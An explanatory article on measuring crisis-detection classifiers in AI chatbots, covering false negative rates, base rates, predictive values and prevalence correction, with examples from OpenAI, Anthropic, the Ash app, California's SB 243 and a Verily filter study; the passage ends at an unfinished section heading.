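# Crisis detection in AI chatbots: what test-set error rates say about real conversations

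## What does a false negative rate measure, and which other error rates is it confused with?

Crisis detection in AI chatbots is the automatic search for conversations where a user may be suicidal, self-harming or otherwise in acute danger, so that the service can point the user to help. Companies that run general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude do this, and so do makers of mental health chatbots. When they or outside researchers report a detector's performance, a central figure is the false negative rate, the share of true crises it misses.

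A detector with a false negative rate of 10% misses one crisis in ten. This rate is easily confused with the share of all conversations in which the detector misses a crisis, or the share of unflagged conversations that contain one. If one conversation in a hundred contains a crisis, both of those shares are about 0.1%, not 10%. The difference matters because developers usually measure detectors on test sets with a large share of risky messages, then run them on real conversations, where very few messages are risky.

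Studies define "crisis" differently. Here it means whatever content a given study counts as needing a crisis response, such as suicidal intent or self-harm.

### How a crisis-flagging system works

The core of the system is a classifier, usually a fairly small AI model that reads the conversation and either flags it or lets it pass. Anthropic, which makes Claude, runs one on Claude.ai. When it flags a conversation, a banner directs the user to a chat with a trained professional, a helpline or other resources for their country.

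The mental health chatbot Ash screens users' messages with two models, according to *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), four of whose six authors work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI. The first model uses embeddings, or numerical summaries of a text's meaning, to flag a broad set of messages that might indicate a risk. A slower large language model then checks the flagged messages and discards those that look harmless. If it confirms a risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and puts Ash into a "risk mitigation mode" for up to five turns, during which the system monitors the chatbot's output more closely. Because both models must agree before the app responds this way, the system can miss a crisis if either the first model fails to flag it or the second discards it.

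A flag can also go to a human. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult user nominate a friend or relative as a contact. If the automated system detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. A small team of trained reviewers then assesses the situation, aiming to finish within an hour. The contact receives a short message, without any transcript, only if the reviewers share the concern.

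The chatbot's own replies may include a helpline number whether or not the classifier flags the conversation. Stamatis and colleagues describe an Ash user who had devised a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and degrees of suicidal urgency. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag the messages, but the chatbot recognised the symbols and offered crisis resources. The classifier's banner can also appear while Ash carries on an ordinary conversation about, for example, a suicidal period years ago.

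A missed flag does not always leave a person without help. Stamatis and colleagues count an end-to-end failure only when neither the classifier's banner nor the chatbot's own reply offered crisis resources. A product whose detector has a high false negative rate can therefore have few end-to-end failures, if the chatbot offers those resources in most of the cases the detector misses.

Published scores for chatbots' replies also differ from false negative rates. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single test messages that involved clear risk. The remaining 1.4% is an error rate for replies and doesn't measure how often the banner classifier misses a crisis. The post gives no figure for that.

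### The two-by-two table

To count a detector's errors, someone has to decide independently which conversations contain a crisis. This judgement, usually a clinician's, is the reference label. Medical researchers used to call it the "gold standard", but Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, notes that many now prefer "reference standard" because the judgement itself is sometimes doubtful. There seems to be only modest doubt about labels for chat transcripts, at least in the Ash study, where two reviewers agreed on 332 of 343 conversations and a third psychologist settled the other 11.

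A hypothetical service has 10,000 conversations, 100 of which contain a crisis. Its detector flags 90% of the crisis conversations and does not flag 95% of the others. Tabulating the detector's output against the reference label gives four cells.

| | Crisis | No crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 true positives (TP) | 495 false positives (FP) | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 false negatives (FN) | 9,405 true negatives (TN) | 9,415 |
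| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

All the usual rates come from these cells, and they differ mainly in what goes underneath the fraction.

| Rate | Formula | Denominator | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence (base rate) | (TP + FN) / all | all conversations | 100 / 10,000 = 1% |
| Sensitivity (recall) | TP / (TP + FN) | crises | 90 / 100 = 90% |
| False negative rate | FN / (TP + FN), or 1 − sensitivity | crises | 10 / 100 = 10% |
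| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | non-crises | 9,405 / 9,900 = 95% |
| False positive rate | FP / (TN + FP), or 1 − specificity | non-crises | 495 / 9,900 = 5% |
| Positive predictive value (precision) | TP / (TP + FP) | flagged conversations | 90 / 585 = 15% |
| Negative predictive value | TN / (TN + FN) | unflagged conversations | 9,405 / 9,415 = 99.89% |
| Missed crises per conversation | FN / all, or false negative rate × prevalence | all conversations | 10 / 10,000 = 0.1% |
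| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | all conversations | 9,495 / 10,000 = 94.95% |

Sensitivity and the false negative rate use only the crisis column, while specificity and the false positive rate use only the non-crisis column. Researchers can therefore measure the two columns on separate groups of people. The statistician Martin Bland gives an example in the University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease*. His team studied whether old rib fractures on an X-ray could help doctors detect alcoholism. Among 74 patients with alcoholic liver disease, 20 had such fractures, a sensitivity of 27%. Among 181 patients with other liver or digestive disorders, 175 had none, a specificity of 97%. Neither calculation requires knowing how common alcoholism is. Predictive values are calculated along the rows, which combine crises and non-crises, so they depend on prevalence.

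The ten misses in the invented service are 10% of the crises, about 0.11% of the unflagged conversations and 0.1% of all conversations. Someone who wants to know how well the detector protects a person in crisis needs the 10% figure. A reviewer deciding whether it is safe to close a conversation the detector didn't flag needs the 0.11% figure. An operator who expects a million such conversations needs the 0.1% figure, which comes to 1,000 missed crises. A company could truthfully write either "our detector misses 10%" or "our detector misses 0.1%".

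### Which rates people mix up

Trevethan is most concerned about people who mistake sensitivity for positive predictive value, or specificity for negative predictive value. Logicians call this mistake confusion of the inverse. It is like concluding that a four-legged animal is probably a dog because dogs usually have four legs. In the example, the detector flags 90% of crises, but only 15% of the conversations it flags are crises. People make the same mistake with false negatives when they take "10% of crises go unflagged" to mean "10% of unflagged conversations are crises", when the true share is about one in 940.

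Professional training only partly prevents these confusions. In *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?*, Whiting, Davenport and colleagues (2015) reviewed 24 studies of how health professionals understand test results. In one study, 76% of doctors picked the correct definition of sensitivity and 61% picked the correct definition of positive predictive value. In another, 13 of 50 general practitioners said they understood these terms, but only one of the 13 could define any of them when interviewed. Five studies found that people reasoned better from counts ("8 of these 10 women") than from probabilities, which is a good reason to give a detector's errors as numbers of conversations before converting them to percentages.

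Weather forecasters have also confused two terms for false alarms. The false alarm *ratio* is the share of warnings that no event follows, while the false alarm *rate* is the share of uneventful occasions on which forecasters issued a warning. For the invented detector, the ratio is 85% and the rate is 5%, though both count the same 495 falsely flagged conversations. The journal *Weather and Forecasting* printed a *Corrigendum* (2009) to an article on this distinction, partly because the article's two-by-two table reversed the standard layout.

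Under the heading "Overall false negative rate", Stamatis and colleagues report three conversations with a chatbot in which a user who had mentioned self-harm received no crisis resources. They divide the three by the 800 conversations that an AI judge had marked as possibly involving suicidal thoughts or self-harm, which gives 0.38%, and by all 20,000 conversations in their sample, which gives 0.015%. The paper states both denominators clearly, but neither is a count of crises, since the 800 include 264 conversations in which clinicians found no suicidal thoughts or self-harm. In the terms of the table above, 0.38% is a rate among suspected cases and 0.015% is a number of misses per conversation. The actual false negative rate would very probably be higher than either.

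### A detector that never flags anything

Accuracy looks like the natural summary of a detector and is close to useless when crises are rare. Suppose the operator of the invented service swaps its detector for one that never flags anything. The replacement is right about all 9,900 harmless conversations and wrong about the 100 crises, so its accuracy is 99%, comfortably above the 94.95% of the detector that caught 90 people. Its specificity is 100%. Its negative predictive value is 9,900 out of 10,000, or 99%. Its false negative rate is 100%. (Its positive predictive value does not exist, because there are no flags to divide by.)

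This problem dates back at least to the tornado forecasts that Finley published in 1884. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a page from an Australian weather research centre, reports that 96.6% of his 2,803 forecasts were correct. A critic pointed out that he could have reached 98.2% by forecasting "no tornado" every time. But that would have missed all 51 tornadoes that occurred, 28 of which Finley predicted.

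Negative predictive value, the share of passed conversations that are free of crisis, can also mislead. If 1% of conversations involve a crisis, a detector that never flags anything has a negative predictive value of 99%. Its false negative rate is 100%, because it misses every crisis. But a detector that flags every conversation has a false negative rate of 0%, so the false negative rate should be reported with the specificity or the false positive rate.

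### Fixing the unit and the definition

These rates mean little until the evaluator has decided whether the detector is classifying messages, conversations or users. Studies of software that marks suspicious areas on medical scans involve a similar choice, because they can count by lesion or by patient. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) bases that choice on what the device is for and how it will affect clinical practice, and calls for definitions of true and false positives that also fit the intended use.

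The choice can change a result completely. Imagine a conversation with 40 user messages, three of which disclose suicidal thoughts, and a detector that flags only the last of the three. Counted by message, it has missed two crises out of three. Counted by conversation it has missed nothing, even if the flag came late. False alarms move the other way. A detector that wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand has a false positive rate of 0.1% by message, but a harmless conversation of 40 messages then has about a 4% chance of at least one false flag, assuming that the errors are independent. (They probably are not, since a user who sets off the detector once is likely to go on in the same vein.)

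Counting by user can produce fewer misses than counting by conversation. The Ash audit counted by session, meaning one conversation, and recorded three misses, all sessions without crisis resources. In one, the user had received resources seven days earlier and received them again three days later. In another, the chatbot recommended the 988 crisis line two sessions later. If the audit had counted whether each user got help within two weeks, it might have recorded one miss instead of three.

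When the unit changes, the definition often changes too. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) counts users whose conversations include explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Its count of messages is broader, covering explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide) or intent. Knowing how many messages a typical user sends is therefore not enough to convert one figure into the other.

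A detector may also be meant to flag more than suicidal users. In Anthropic's protocol for suicide and self-harm risk, detection includes users who want guidance on helping someone else in distress, and fiction with significant themes of suicide or self-harm. If a novelist's chapter on suicide triggers the banner, the classifier has worked as intended, but an outside evaluator who looks only for users at risk would count the banner as a false positive.

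Changing the definition of a positive can change the measured rates even when the detector stays the same. Suppose that 250 of the invented service's conversations are fiction about suicide, and that the detector flags 200 of them. Under the narrow definition, which excludes fiction, those 200 are false alarms and the false negative rate is 10%. Under a definition that includes fiction, there are 350 positives, of which the detector catches 290 and misses 60. The false negative rate rises to 17%, and the positive predictive value rises from 15% to 50%.

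Severity raises the same problem. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a validation study of the open-source safety test VERA-MH, gives each simulated user one of four levels of suicide risk: none, low, high or immediate. To calculate a single false negative rate from this scale, an evaluator has to decide whether "low" counts as a crisis. Low-risk users are presumably harder to spot, so including them would tend to raise the rate.

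### Why developers build enriched test sets

A false negative rate is the share of crises that a detector misses, so measuring it requires a set of known crises, and random samples of traffic contain very few. OpenAI estimates that about one in 2,000 messages shows signs of suicidal ideation or intent. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 messages would contain an average of 0.5 crises, and about three in five such samples would contain none. To collect 100 crises, clinicians would have to read about 200,000 messages. Even then, an observed false negative rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way.

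Developers get around this with an enriched test set, which has a larger share of risky items than real traffic does. They may take the risky items from real conversations, write them, or have a language model play the user. The VERA-MH study used a language model to play users based on ten profiles, which varied in risk and in how openly the simulated person disclosed distress. It generated 90 conversations with three general-purpose chatbots for clinicians to rate. Anthropic's single-message tests are also synthetic, and consist of clearly concerning requests, benign ones such as questions about suicide prevention research, and ambiguous ones.

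Medical device testing has long done something similar. The FDA accepts that a trial in ordinary clinical conditions may be impractical for a very rare disease because it would need too many patients, so it allows developers to use a collection of past cases with extra diseased ones added. It treats a "stress test" as a separate option, in which the developer adds cases that are harder than those in routine practice. This changes the case mix (the balance of easy and difficult cases) as well as the proportion of sick patients.

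OpenAI uses the harder kind of test to check how ChatGPT replies in sensitive conversations. The company says it doesn't rely on measurements of real use alone because these conversations are rare. It also says it chooses examples that are likely to draw out a bad response, so that its models don't score near-perfect marks and it can still see them improve. OpenAI warns that the resulting error rates "are not representative of average production traffic".

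## How rare are crises in real chatbot traffic, and how is that known?

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Among messages, 0.05% contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. Possible signs of psychosis or mania were rarer, at 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. (Some users show signs of more than one problem, so adding the shares would count them twice.)

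Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* multiplied these shares by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users and got 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning and 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania. By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), which gives no new estimate of prevalence. Applying the old 0.15% for suicidal planning to the new total would give 1.35 million people, but the mix of users may have changed. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) describes growth across age groups and in more countries, and suicide risk varies with age and country.

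The estimates cover what people type into ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to how many users are suicidal. Platformer also cites a figure from the National Alliance on Mental Illness, a US advocacy group, that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That is 84 times OpenAI's 0.15%, but it covers serious thoughts over a year in one age group in one country, while OpenAI's figure covers explicit signs of planning in a single week. Many people with such thoughts presumably never mention them to a chatbot.

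OpenAI calls its figures an initial analysis. It warns that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly, and that later figures may not be comparable with these. If its next estimate were 0.10% of users, that alone would not show that suicidal planning had fallen by a third.

### Why the user figure is higher than the message figure

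A user counts in the weekly figure if any of their conversations qualifies. The same person's requests for recipes or help with a spreadsheet don't affect that figure, but they do lower the share of messages that show signs of a crisis. If both figures used one definition, they would be related like this:

message share = user share × (crisis messages per affected user ÷ messages per average user)

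OpenAI describes its user and message figures for psychosis and mania in the same terms, and the share of users is seven times the share of messages. That would fit a service where the average user sends 35 messages a week and the average affected user sends five that show signs of psychosis or mania. The ratio is very approximate because the published message share, 0.01%, is rounded. The unrounded share could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, so the true ratio could be as low as 4 or as high as 15.

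The ratio for suicide is only three. One likely reason is that the message figure uses the broader definition. Suicidal users may also return to the subject more often than users with psychosis or mania. The published figures can't separate these explanations.

The share of users in crisis rises as the measurement period gets longer, while the share of messages has no such tendency. Someone who has one crisis in a year counts toward the weekly share of users in only one week out of 52, but counts toward the yearly share. In a post on how ChatGPT uses context in sensitive conversations, OpenAI notes that signals of risk can be spread across messages. A count that judges each message separately could therefore miss some crises that a count of users might catch.

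### A mental health app and a research dataset

Crises are much more common on Ash, the mental health chatbot, than on ChatGPT. Stamatis and colleagues report that clinicians found suicidal thoughts or non-suicidal self-injury in 1.0% of a random sample of 600 Ash conversations. That is only six conversations, so the true share could plausibly be from 0.4% to 2.2%. Even 0.4% is eight times ChatGPT's share of messages. Part of the gap comes from counting conversations instead of messages. But people also open Ash to talk about their mental health, and most people probably open ChatGPT for something else.

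*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025), a study of how five language models respond to people in crisis, reports a much higher figure. The researchers pooled 12 public datasets containing about 239,000 texts about mental health and drew 2,046 at random. A language model sorted these into six types of crisis and a "no crisis" category. It labeled 18.6% as suicidal ideation and another 21% as other crises, such as self-harm and panic attacks. The researchers write that this distribution "mirrors real-world prevalence".

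This is far off as a claim about chatbot traffic, since 18.6% is about 370 times the share for ChatGPT messages and 19 times the share for Ash conversations. The researchers may have meant only that harmless texts outnumber each type of crisis, which is true of all three sources. They drew texts at random, which preserved the mix in the pool, but that mix depended on which datasets they had included. One of the 12 datasets contains 66,000 texts about suicidal ideation, and the largest consists of 100,000 synthetic texts. The unit also differs from both ChatGPT's and Ash's, because the researchers merged the user's side of each conversation into a single text.

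| Source | Unit | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | users active in a week | explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | messages | explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent | 0.05% |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | users active in a week | possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | messages | possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.01% |
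| Ash (Stamatis and colleagues) | conversations | suicidal thoughts or non-suicidal self-injury | 1.0% |
| Pooled datasets (Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues) | texts, some of them merged conversations | suicidal ideation | 18.6% |

### Why the flag rate differs from the prevalence

Clinicians can read 600 conversations, but a company that wants to find rare crises among hundreds of millions of users needs an automated detector, and the detector's errors affect the estimate of how common crises are. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that its system has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations. To count the false positives, the company would need to know which conversations are truly unsafe, and it was using the detector to find that out.

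The share of messages that a detector flags has two parts. The first is the crises it catches, equal to sensitivity times prevalence. The second is the harmless messages it flags by mistake, equal to the false positive rate times the share of messages that are harmless. Together they give:

flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

If 0.05% of a million messages are crises, there are 500 crises. A detector with a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 99.2% would flag 495 of them, along with 0.8% of the 999,500 harmless messages, or 7,996. In total it would flag 8,491 messages, or 0.85%. An operator who mistook this flag rate for the prevalence would estimate about 17 times as many crises as there were.

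The flag rate is also a poor measure of whether crises are becoming more common. If the number of crises in this example doubled, the flag rate would rise only from 0.85% to 0.90%. It would rise more, to 0.95%, if the number of crises stayed the same but specificity fell from 99.2% to 99.1%. A small change to the detector could therefore be mistaken for a large increase in suicidal users.

Changing the threshold can have an even larger effect. Stamatis and colleagues ran an AI judge four times on each of 10,000 Ash conversations from September 2025. The judge flagged 5.8% of them at least once, but only 2.6% at least three times.

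This matters little when crises are common. On a dataset where 18.6% of the texts are crises, the detector in the example would flag 19.1%, which is close to the true share.

The formula also limits how OpenAI could have arrived at its figures, because any detector that does better than chance has a flag rate at least as high as its false positive rate. If 0.05% of messages is the share that OpenAI's system flagged, the system's specificity must be at least 99.95%. The 0.01% figure for signs of psychosis or mania would require at least 99.99%. OpenAI does not explain whether it published raw flag rates, corrected them with a formula or had people check the flagged messages.

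Checking flagged messages would remove the false positives but would not recover the crises the system missed. If the system catches only 60% of crises, and checking confirms that 0.05% of messages are crises, the true prevalence would be about 0.08%.

### Correcting the estimate

An operator that knows its detector's sensitivity and specificity can work backwards from the flag rate. Rearranging the formula gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978:

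prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The top of the fraction subtracts the false positive rate from the flag rate. The bottom adjusts the difference for missed crises and for the fact that only harmless messages can produce false positives. In the example, the top is 0.8491% − 0.8%, or 0.0491%, and the bottom is 0.982, so the true prevalence is 0.05%.

This calculation works only because the example gives the exact specificity. The numerator is a small difference between two much larger numbers, so a slight error in either can be larger than the difference itself. The next table keeps the flag rate at 0.8491% and the sensitivity at 99%, and changes only the specificity the operator assumes.

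| Assumed specificity | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|
| 98.1% | −1.08% |
| 99.1% | −0.05% |
| 99.2% (the true value) | 0.05% |
| 99.3% | 0.15% |
| 99.7% | 0.56% |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the assumed false positive rate either triples the estimated prevalence or makes it negative. The estimate is negative when the detector flags fewer messages than the assumed rate would produce with no crises at all. Prevalence can't be negative, but rounding the estimate up to zero would only hide the problem.

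The first and last rows show a realistic degree of uncertainty. Stamatis and colleagues tested their AI judge on 594 conversations without a crisis and measured a specificity of 99.2% (95% confidence interval 98.1% to 99.7%). An operator equally uncertain about its own detector's specificity could estimate the prevalence at anywhere from below zero to 11 times its true value. If the true prevalence were 18.6%, the same uncertainty would only move the estimate between 17.7% and 19.0%.

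Uncertainty about sensitivity affects the estimate less. If the operator in the example assumed a sensitivity of 54% instead of 99%, the corrected prevalence would rise from 0.05% to 0.09%. That is a large error, but the estimate stays positive and less than doubles.

Measuring specificity on more harmless messages would make the prevalence estimate more precise. With a specificity of about 99.2%, distinguishing a prevalence of 0.05% from zero would take roughly 120,000 labelled harmless messages, and estimating prevalence to within 0.01 percentage points would take about three million. A more specific detector would need fewer.

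The messages would also have to come from real traffic. Developers often fill test sets with harmless messages that look alarming, and a detector probably has lower specificity on those than on everyday conversations. Using that lower figure in the correction would subtract too many false positives and make the estimate too low.

### California's count of crisis referrals

California will soon publish a figure that readers could easily mistake for a measure of how common crises are. *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), which the governor approved on 13 October 2025, applies to companion chatbots, defined as AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many interactions. Operators must have a protocol that includes referring users who express suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm to a crisis service, such as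 a suicide hotline.

From 1 July 2027, operators must also report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online. Each report must describe the operator's protocols for handling suicidal ideation and include the number of crisis referral notifications it issued in the preceding calendar year. The first reports should therefore cover notifications from 2026. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses therapists, gave the same start date in its April 2026 summary of the law.

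The number of referrals is not enough to calculate prevalence, because the report will not include the number of users, conversations or messages. A service could have 50,000 referrals because a large share of its users are in crisis, or because it has many users. One person may also receive several referrals, and some referrals go to people who are not in crisis, such as novelists who trigger Anthropic's banner. Operators may disagree about whether to count referrals to people not in crisis, since the law refers to notifications for users who express suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. They may also disagree about whether a hotline number in the chatbot's own reply counts as a notification.

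The number of referrals also doesn't reveal a detector's error rate. Suppose two companies each handle a million messages, 500 of which are crises, and both refer every user whose message their detector flags. Both detectors have a specificity of 99.2%, but one catches 99% of crises and the other only 50%. The first company would report 8,491 referrals and the second 8,246. The counts differ by 3%, though the first company missed five crises and the second missed 250. If the second company then raised its specificity to 99.9% and still missed 250 crises, its count would fall to about 1,250, and someone reading its annual reports might think that far fewer of its users were in crisis.

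An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal ideation, according to a California Legislature analysis. Those reports would also have counted flags, with the same problems. But that version also included regular independent third-party audits of operators' compliance, which the final law does not.

OpenAI has released a similar count for a different risk. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline for judging the number. An operator could provide a baseline for its crisis referrals by publishing its total number of conversations and the results of a clinical review of a sample of them. In California, it would have to publish these separately from its annual report, which the law limits to the referral count and the protocols.

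## Why are most alarms false when crises are rare, even with an accurate detector?

In the earlier example, where 500 of a million messages were crises, a detector with a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 99.2% flagged 8,491 messages. Only 495 of those were crises, so about 94% of its alarms were false.

The detector wrongly flags only 0.8% of harmless messages, but it checks 1,999 of them for every crisis. It therefore raises about 16 false alarms for each crisis it catches.

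### Deriving the predictive values

Bayes' theorem converts sensitivity, P(flag | crisis), into positive predictive value, P(crisis | flag). The vertical bar means "given":

P(crisis | flag) = P(flag | crisis) × P(crisis) ÷ P(flag)

P(crisis) is the prevalence and P(flag) is the flag rate. Substituting the earlier formula for the flag rate gives:

positive predictive value = sensitivity × prevalence ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

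The same reasoning for unflagged messages gives:

negative predictive value = specificity × (1 − prevalence) ÷ [specificity × (1 − prevalence) + (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence]

In the example, the positive predictive value is 5.8% (0.0495% ÷ 0.8491%). The negative predictive value is 99.9995%, so about one unflagged message in 198,000 is a missed crisis. Without a detector, one message in 2,000 would be a missed crisis.

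As a condition gets rarer, a positive test result becomes less likely to be correct and a negative result more likely. Altman and Bland (1994) illustrate this with a liver scan in *Diagnostic tests 2*, published in the *BMJ*. In a study where 75% of patients had an abnormal liver, 88% of the abnormal scans were correct. If only 25% of patients had an abnormal liver, 45% of the abnormal scans and 95% of the normal scans would be correct. When doctors screen the general population, Altman and Bland write, it is "inevitable" that many of the positive results will be false.

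### Odds and the likelihood ratio

The formula is easier to use with odds, which here means the number of crises for each harmless message. Bayes' theorem also gives the probability that a flagged message is harmless:

P(harmless | flag) = P(flag | harmless) × P(harmless) ÷ P(flag)

Dividing the equation for crises by this one cancels P(flag) and leaves:

odds of a crisis after a flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

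likelihood ratio = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the detector is to flag a crisis than a harmless message. For the example detector it is 0.99 ÷ 0.008, or about 124. The odds of a crisis are 1 to 1,999 before a flag, so they are 124 to 1,999 after one, or about 1 to 16.

This form separates the effect of the detector from the effect of how common crises are. Altman and Bland's liver scan had a likelihood ratio of only 2.4, yet 88% of its positive results were correct, because the odds of disease were 3 to 1 before the scan. The crisis detector's likelihood ratio is about 50 times higher, but only 6% of its flags are correct because crises are so rare.

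The detector's flags are still informative. On average, someone would have to read 2,000 unfiltered messages to find one crisis, but only 17 flagged messages.

### Meehl and Rosen's warning

Suicide was one of the first examples psychologists used to describe this problem. *Detection of Suicidal Patients* (Rosen, 1954) used it to show the limits of predicting any infrequent event. *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (Meehl and Rosen, 1955) applied the argument to psychological tests in general.

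Meehl and Rosen proposed that a test should, at minimum, produce more correct decisions than someone could make from the base rates alone. They complained that it was difficult or impossible to tell whether most published tests met this standard, partly because test developers "virtually never" reported base rates.

The example detector makes 8,001 errors in a million messages, while a detector that never flags anything makes 500. Each crisis a detector catches subtracts one error from that 500, and each false alarm adds one, so a detector beats that total only if more than half of its flags are correct.

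But counting errors this way gives an unnecessary helpline banner the same weight as a missed suicidal user. An operator may reasonably accept many false alarms for each crisis detected. How many depends on the relative harm of the two errors, which error counts don't measure.

*Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, a later article in *Psychological Science*, says Meehl and Rosen also noticed that their colleagues were prone to confusion of the inverse. In testing, this means mistaking sensitivity (the share of people with a condition who test positive) for predictive value (the share of people testing positive who have the condition). The two can differ widely. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of a mammogram with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive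 have it. Signs of suicidal thoughts in ChatGPT messages are one-twentieth as common as cancer in that example.

### The Verily study

The running example uses the sensitivity and specificity of a real detector, a filter made by the health company Verily. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested it in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*. Eight of the nine authors report working for Verily and owning equity in it. The filter is a large language model given detailed instructions to decide whether a message contains a crisis and then what kind. "Crisis" here covers abuse, neglect, eating-disorder behaviours, psychosis, self-harm, suicide, substance misuse and violence towards others.

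For the main test, the researchers used language models to write 1,800 messages, half of them describing crises. Two clinicians labelled every message and agreed almost perfectly, perhaps because the messages were so clear. Of the crisis messages, 91.1% stated the risk explicitly and the rest were ambiguous. Some (8.6%) used slang or coded terms, such as "unalive". The 900 harmless messages were about topics such as appointments, billing, lab results and diet.

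The filter caught 891 of the 900 crises and wrongly flagged seven of the 900 harmless messages. Its sensitivity was 99.0% (95% confidence interval 98.1% to 99.5%) and its specificity was 99.2% (98.4% to 99.6%).

The researchers then tested the filter on 794 human-written messages from the suicide and self-harm category of Aegis 2.0, a public safety dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Two clinicians checked the labels and changed 55 of them, after which half the messages were labeled crises. The filter's sensitivity barely changed, at 98.2%, but its specificity fell to 85.9%. It wrongly flagged 56 of the 397 harmless messages, a false positive rate 18 times as high as on Verily's own set, because the two sets contain different kinds of messages. Its likelihood ratio dropped from 124 to 7.

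On Verily's test set, 99.2% of the filter's flags were correct, but half of the messages in the set were crises. Nelson and colleagues recognised that this figure would not hold in practice, so they projected the positive predictive value at prevalences from 0.5% to 5% for the filter and two general-purpose ones, OpenAI's omni-moderation model and NVIDIA's NeMo guardrail. The table gives their projections. The last column, which is not from the study, applies the same formula to a prevalence of 0.05%, OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT messages.

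| Filter and test set | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags correct at 5% | At 2% | At 1% | At 0.5% | At 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily filter, Verily set | 99.0% | 99.2% | 86.7% | 71.6% | 55.6% | 38.3% | 5.8% |
| OpenAI filter, Verily set | 41.9% | 99.9% | 95.7% | 89.5% | 80.9% | 67.8% | 17.3% |
| NVIDIA filter, Verily set | 75.9% | 75.6% | 14.1% | 6.0% | 3.0% | 1.5% | 0.16% |
| Verily filter, Aegis set | 98.2% | 85.9% | 26.8% | 12.4% | 6.6% | 3.4% | 0.35% |
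| OpenAI filter, Aegis set | 88.2% | 89.9% | 31.5% | 15.1% | 8.1% | 4.2% | 0.44% |
| NVIDIA filter, Aegis set | 90.7% | 88.6% | 29.5% | 14.0% | 7.4% | 3.8% | 0.40% |

If 500 of a million messages (0.05%) were crises, the Verily filter would catch 495, miss five and raise about 8,000 false alarms at the error rates measured on Verily's set. At the error rates measured on Aegis, it would catch 491, miss nine and raise about 141,000 false alarms, so only one flag in 288 would be correct.

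These numbers illustrate the effect of prevalence and are not a forecast for ChatGPT. OpenAI's 0.05% covers only suicidal ideation and intent, while Verily's definition of a crisis is much broader and would presumably give a higher prevalence. If the prevalence were doubled to 0.1%, the share of correct flags would rise from 6% to 11%. ChatGPT's harmless messages also include fiction, homework and computer code, which may trigger the filter more or less often than questions about billing.

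Nelson and colleagues conclude that such a filter raises too many false alarms to run on its own, and that people should review the messages it flags. Based on the Aegis figures, reviewers would read 288 messages for each crisis they found.

### A filter that misses more crises but has more reliable flags

On Verily's set, OpenAI's filter missed 523 of the 900 crises but still has the highest projected predictive value at every prevalence in the table. It wrongly flagged only one harmless message, compared with seven for Verily's filter. When crises are rare, that difference affects predictive value more than the hundreds of extra misses do.

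| Per million messages, 500 of them crises | Verily filter | OpenAI filter |
|---|---|---|
| Crises caught | 495 | 210 |
| Crises missed | 5 | 290 |
| False alarms | about 8,000 | about 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 6% | 17% |

An operator who chose between them by predictive value alone would pick the one that misses 58 times as many crises.

The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI's filter, which was not designed to detect everything that Verily counts as a crisis. It flagged only 10% of the messages about neglect and 21% of those showing psychosis, but 68% of those about suicide and 92% of those about violence towards others. (For suicide, that still leaves about a third unflagged.)

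The evidence that OpenAI's filter produces more reliable flags is also weak, because it rests on a difference of six messages. Nelson and colleagues found no significant difference in specificity between the two filters (p = 0.094, against a threshold of 0.017). On Aegis, OpenAI's filter kept only a slight lead in predictive value. At 0.05% prevalence, fewer than one flag in 200 would be correct for any of the three.

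### How specific would a detector have to be?

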